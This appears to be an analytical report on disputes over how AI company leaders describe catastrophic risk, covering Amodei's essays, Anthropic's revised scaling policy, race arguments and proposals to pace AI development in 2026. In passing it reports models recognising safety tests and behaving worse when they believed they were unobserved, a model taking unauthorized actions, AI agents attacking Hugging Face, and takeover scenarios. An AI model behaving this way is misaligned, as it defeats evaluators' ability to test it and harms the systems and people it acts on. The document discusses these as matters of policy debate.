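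The first statement is about Anthropic's own conduct and the second appears in a discussion of what governments should do, so they are not exact opposites. But if the warning signs are likely to be sudden and hard to spot, waiting for them is as risky for a government as for a company. Amodei also writes that some of the traps in training may become evident only when it is too late. He reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its safety tests as tests, and that an experimental model behaved worse when researchers altered its beliefs to make it think it was not being evaluated. A dangerous model might therefore look safe during testing.

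Stewart also wondered what evidence Amodei was waiting for, given the many existing demonstrations of misbehaviour. Amodei lists many of them in the essay but doesn't say what further finding would be enough. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a related problem. He wanted Amodei to separate what a reasonable government should do from what governments are likely to do when political will is limited. He guessed that Amodei would support very strong action if the will existed. Amodei didn't say in January whether he would, though he has since called for a slowdown.

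### Two years of trial and error

Amodei thinks there is a decent chance that powerful AI will arrive within one to two years and a very strong chance that it will arrive within the next few. He also thinks AI may reach the point where each generation builds the next on its own within one to two years.

Amodei says that time is short, and he ends the main text of his essay with "We have no time to lose." But his plan for government works in stages. Transparency laws require companies to disclose what they find, the disclosures show how serious the risks are, and legislators then write narrower rules "over the coming years". If powerful AI had come in January 2027, the early end of his forecast, legislators would have had twelve months for all of these stages, so Stewart's charge is fair here. Amodei does suggest gaining time by denying chips to authoritarian countries, so that democracies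 can use a lead of a few years to build more carefully, but he says that American policymakers have largely rejected this idea.

Amodei may be less worried about the schedule because he expects less from the systems that come after the geniuses. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an interview in which he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses at the tasks under discussion. The post's author takes him to mean that even great intelligence has to wait for experiments. If that is right, later systems will be less of a leap, and lessons from earlier ones are more likely to apply to them.

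Greenblatt and Mowshowitz both object that the essay more or less stops at the country of geniuses, even though millions of such minds would quickly build far more capable successors. Greenblatt doesn't think current methods would work on those successors. Even without successors, Amodei says the geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they chose to try, and a takeover would leave no chance to learn from the mistake.

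### How others read it

Mowshowitz quotes Stewart's post with approval, especially the point about unnamed critics, and says some of Amodei's descriptions amount to "a clear strawman". He dislikes the phrase "autonomy risks", which sounds far milder than AI taking over or everyone dying. Yet he calls the essay "a mild positive update on Anthropic" and thinks it offers a lot to readers who know only the basics.

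Greenblatt, too, agrees with the essay's core message that AI poses massive risks and humanity may well handle them badly. He puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%, and objects to Amodei treating such estimates as doomerism. He grants that some people argue for high risk in a sensationalist way, but says that doesn't make the estimate unreasonable, and that Amodei wouldn't want to answer for everyone who thinks the risk is low. Greenblatt also says that members of Anthropic's own alignment team think the risk is much higher than Amodei implies, and he wishes the essay had engaged with them.

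Nobody at Anthropic seems to have answered Stewart's post publicly, but Joe Carlsmith, who works there, has addressed MIRI's argument. His *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* reviews and criticises a central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Anthropic and Dario's dream*, which reports Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, criticises the company, though its author thinks the people there are honest but badly mistaken about how hard the problem is.

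Later in 2026, after an Anthropic engineer resigned in protest at the race to superintelligence, other employees spoke much more bluntly than Amodei had. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quotes Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10% and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

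Newport, a computer scientist who doubts that current kinds of AI could become superintelligent by themselves, called this rhetoric "deranged" and compared the companies' leaders to prophets of a Messianic age. His reaction fit Amodei's warning that talk of doom would sound religious and cause a backlash. But Newport was angry at the companies, and wanted them to stop racing to build the riskiest systems.

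## If company leaders believe the danger is real, why do they keep building?

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, 2026).

That explains why a company takes the risk, but it doesn't answer Stewart's charge that the companies are gambling with humanity's survival without its consent. "Everybody has a stake in it," he told Shapira, and he urged listeners to form their own opinions. The companies partly agree. In June 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported OpenAI's view that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules. But the companies are building the systems while they wait for those rules, so the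 public may get its say only after the companies have taken much of the risk.

### Could anyone stop?

In his January essay, Amodei called a pause "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from data and raw computation. Stewart told Shapira that this view could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because if everyone believes that coordination is impossible, nobody has a reason to hold back.

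He also thought it was untrue, because the raw computation comes from chips that are extremely hard to make. He said Amodei would be right if AI needed only water, but it needs advanced chips, so governments can limit who gets them. Proposals for a moratorium focus on that. Stewart isn't optimistic that countries will agree, but he thinks it is worth trying.

Amodei can't easily reject the point about chips, because his own plan for slowing China depends on it. Still, a pause is harder to arrange than an export ban, because it requires rivals to check on each other, while the United States can refuse to sell chips without anyone's agreement. Chip limits also become less effective as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

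### The race argument

Amodei sets out his reasons for building in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The argument has four steps:

1. Many companies and countries can build powerful AI, and they will do so whether or not any one company takes part.
2. The size of the danger depends on how carefully they build it.
3. A careful company near the front can develop safety methods that others adopt, and can put pressure on them to do so.
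4. By taking part, that company therefore makes the total risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist.

Amodei calls the third step a "Race to the Top", which works partly through hiring. When somebody joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few people have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

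Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But Jacob Coxon, an engineer who resigned from Anthropic that September, said people there think that no rival will act as responsibly as they will, and that they therefore have the best chance of building superpowerful AI safely if they get there first.

Either version requires that rivals would make nearly as much progress without the careful company. The company also has to be substantially safer than its rivals, and its presence must not speed everyone up so much that it cancels the benefit.

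Some made-up numbers show how these conditions interact. Suppose a reckless developer would cause a catastrophe 50% of the time and a careful one 30% of the time. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 50%. If it joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the risk is:

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 50% = 40%

Suppose the extra competition makes everyone hurry, adding ten points to both figures. The risk returns to 50%, so the careful company has not lowered it by taking part. But if reckless rivals copy enough of its methods to take ten points off their own figure, the total drops to 45% and taking part is worthwhile again.

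Stewart puts the danger from current methods at over 90%, which leaves a careful developer much less to gain by joining the race. If the careful developer's risk were 90% and the reckless one's 95%, joining would reduce the risk by two and a half percentage points at most, and a little extra haste would cancel that reduction. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far care can reduce the risk. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

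He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz responds to both admissions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that even Anthropic's "top" is woefully inadequate.

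### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks, is a good test of the race argument because Anthropic designed it partly to start a race to the top. The first version, from September 2023, consisted of if-then rules. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards, or stop if they weren't ready. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe this as a commitment to pause.

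Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Slower laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Second, politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers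 was "currently not possible".

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding, and it reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. It says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

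Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic could always revise the RSP. The policy had also always contained an escape clause, which warned in version 2 that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Karnofsky accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not back out of, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He thought the policy was always supposed to work by leading to regulation, and that anyone trying a completely new kind of framework should expect it to change dramatically.

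Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP did bind the company. They said Anthropic might revise the policy as it learned more, but not that its commitment depended on other companies making the same one. If the commitment had always been conditional, he argued, Anthropic could have stated that directly in the RSP.

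Karnofsky has the stronger argument about what the text says, but Habryka has the stronger argument about how people reasonably understood it. Offering to stop only if others stop is a sensible strategy in a race. But a company that wants rivals to accept such an offer has to publicize it, and Anthropic's employees were evidently telling people something else.

The history of the RSP partly supports the race argument. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the ideas helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. It also says the policy led it to build better safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, which it turned on in May 2025. Rivals were willing to publish a framework and block some dangerous requests. Keeping the promise to stop would have been a much bigger sacrifice, and Anthropic gave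 that promise up because rivals weren't bound by anything similar. The critical post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The race argument depends on a careful company behaving differently when its rivals are careless, but the escape clause applied in that case.

Stewart had already learned how hard it can be to establish what a company has promised. In MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), he based his claim about broken agreements from the UK's AI Safety Summit on Politico's reporting. The British prime minister had announced that labs and governments would test new models together before release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared theirs with the UK's AI Safety Institute beforehand, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #34*.

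Stewart added his correction to the 14 May newsletter the next day. After reading more discussion, he was "highly uncertain" whether the labs had made specific commitments, what those were, and whether anyone had broken them. He had taken a politician's announcement as proof that the companies had made a promise, and he was right to withdraw the charge.

### The call to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included OpenAI's Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

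Coxon resigned in early September, after three years of research on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He said OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them and raced anyway. Hubinger was replying to Coxon when he gave his estimate of over 10% and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He agreed with Coxon about how seriously people at Anthropic took the danger. He believed the company was trying its best, but said it was "not clearly on track" to have a plan. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, Marks said that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

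Hubinger's figure doesn't strictly contradict Amodei's later statement that the risks can be made very small, because Hubinger was estimating what will happen and Amodei was describing what could happen if people choose well. But if Anthropic doesn't have a plan for aligning superintelligence, it doesn't yet know all the right choices.

Within days of the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models also alarmed him, and he worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet.

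He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. In a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI.

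Some of Stewart's January complaints apply less to this essay. Amodei no longer suggests that there is time to proceed at full speed, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies have taken long enough to make their models safe. That puts some of the burden of proof on the developer, as Stewart had asked. Amodei also reasons from a small incident to a much larger one that hasn't happened, a kind of inference he had distrusted when pessimists made it. He complains that people have accused Anthropic of "doomerism" for speaking about the risks, but he doesn't apologize for having used the word himself.

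Amodei still opposes a pause. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", saying that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Stewart had thought the January essay implied that a pause would be good if it were possible, and had wished Amodei would say so, but in November Amodei said nearly the opposite.

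His view that a pause made little sense in 2023 is also open to question. He thinks nobody would have known what to do with the time, and he compares studying that period's weak models to learn about alignment with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, in his view, are far more informative, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to develop ways of checking that everybody had slowed down, which the July statement says the world still lacks.

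### What the companies have done since

Both companies had paused some training or releases before Amodei's essay appeared, "but neither is stopping" (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). OpenAI told reporters it had started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, about two weeks before Altman endorsed the slowdown. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

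At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Three weeks later METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help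 other developers move faster. Outsiders can now learn what an independent group thinks, but they can't check much of its reasoning. There is also a safety argument for this secrecy, since publishing the details might speed up the race.

With his November essay, Amodei announced some voluntary delays. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help develop the next one, and will put off one large training run by six weeks. He also wants a law initially requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

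| Measure | Estimated delay (median) |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |

These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. They are still much smaller than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. A six-week delay gains so little because research continues in the meantime. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and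 try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. He is close to Stewart on trying for a treaty, and he still takes the race seriously.

### Do they mean it?

Some critics think the warnings are a sales pitch or a bid for favourable regulation. When Amodei called for a slowdown, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

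In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that such theories are clearly false and that AI safety would make an incredibly stupid corporate plot. He says that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei was discussing the risk with Yudkowsky in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate. He then hired an adviser, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO.

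The early dates are his best evidence, because Anthropic did not exist in 2013 and nobody could have been trying to raise its share price. They show that Amodei's fear is genuine, but a sincere person can still come to favour policies that suit his company.

Stewart's complaint, though, is that the companies describe the danger too mildly, and Alexander's evidence doesn't rebut that. If anything, it makes the charge of gambling more serious, because people who believe their own warnings know what they are risking. Coxon supports Stewart, writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He is only one former employee, though Marks's remark about seniority fits his account. In the week that Hubinger wrote about AI killing all humans, the specific harm Amodei put a figure on was a botnet that might cause hundreds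 of billions of dollars in damage.
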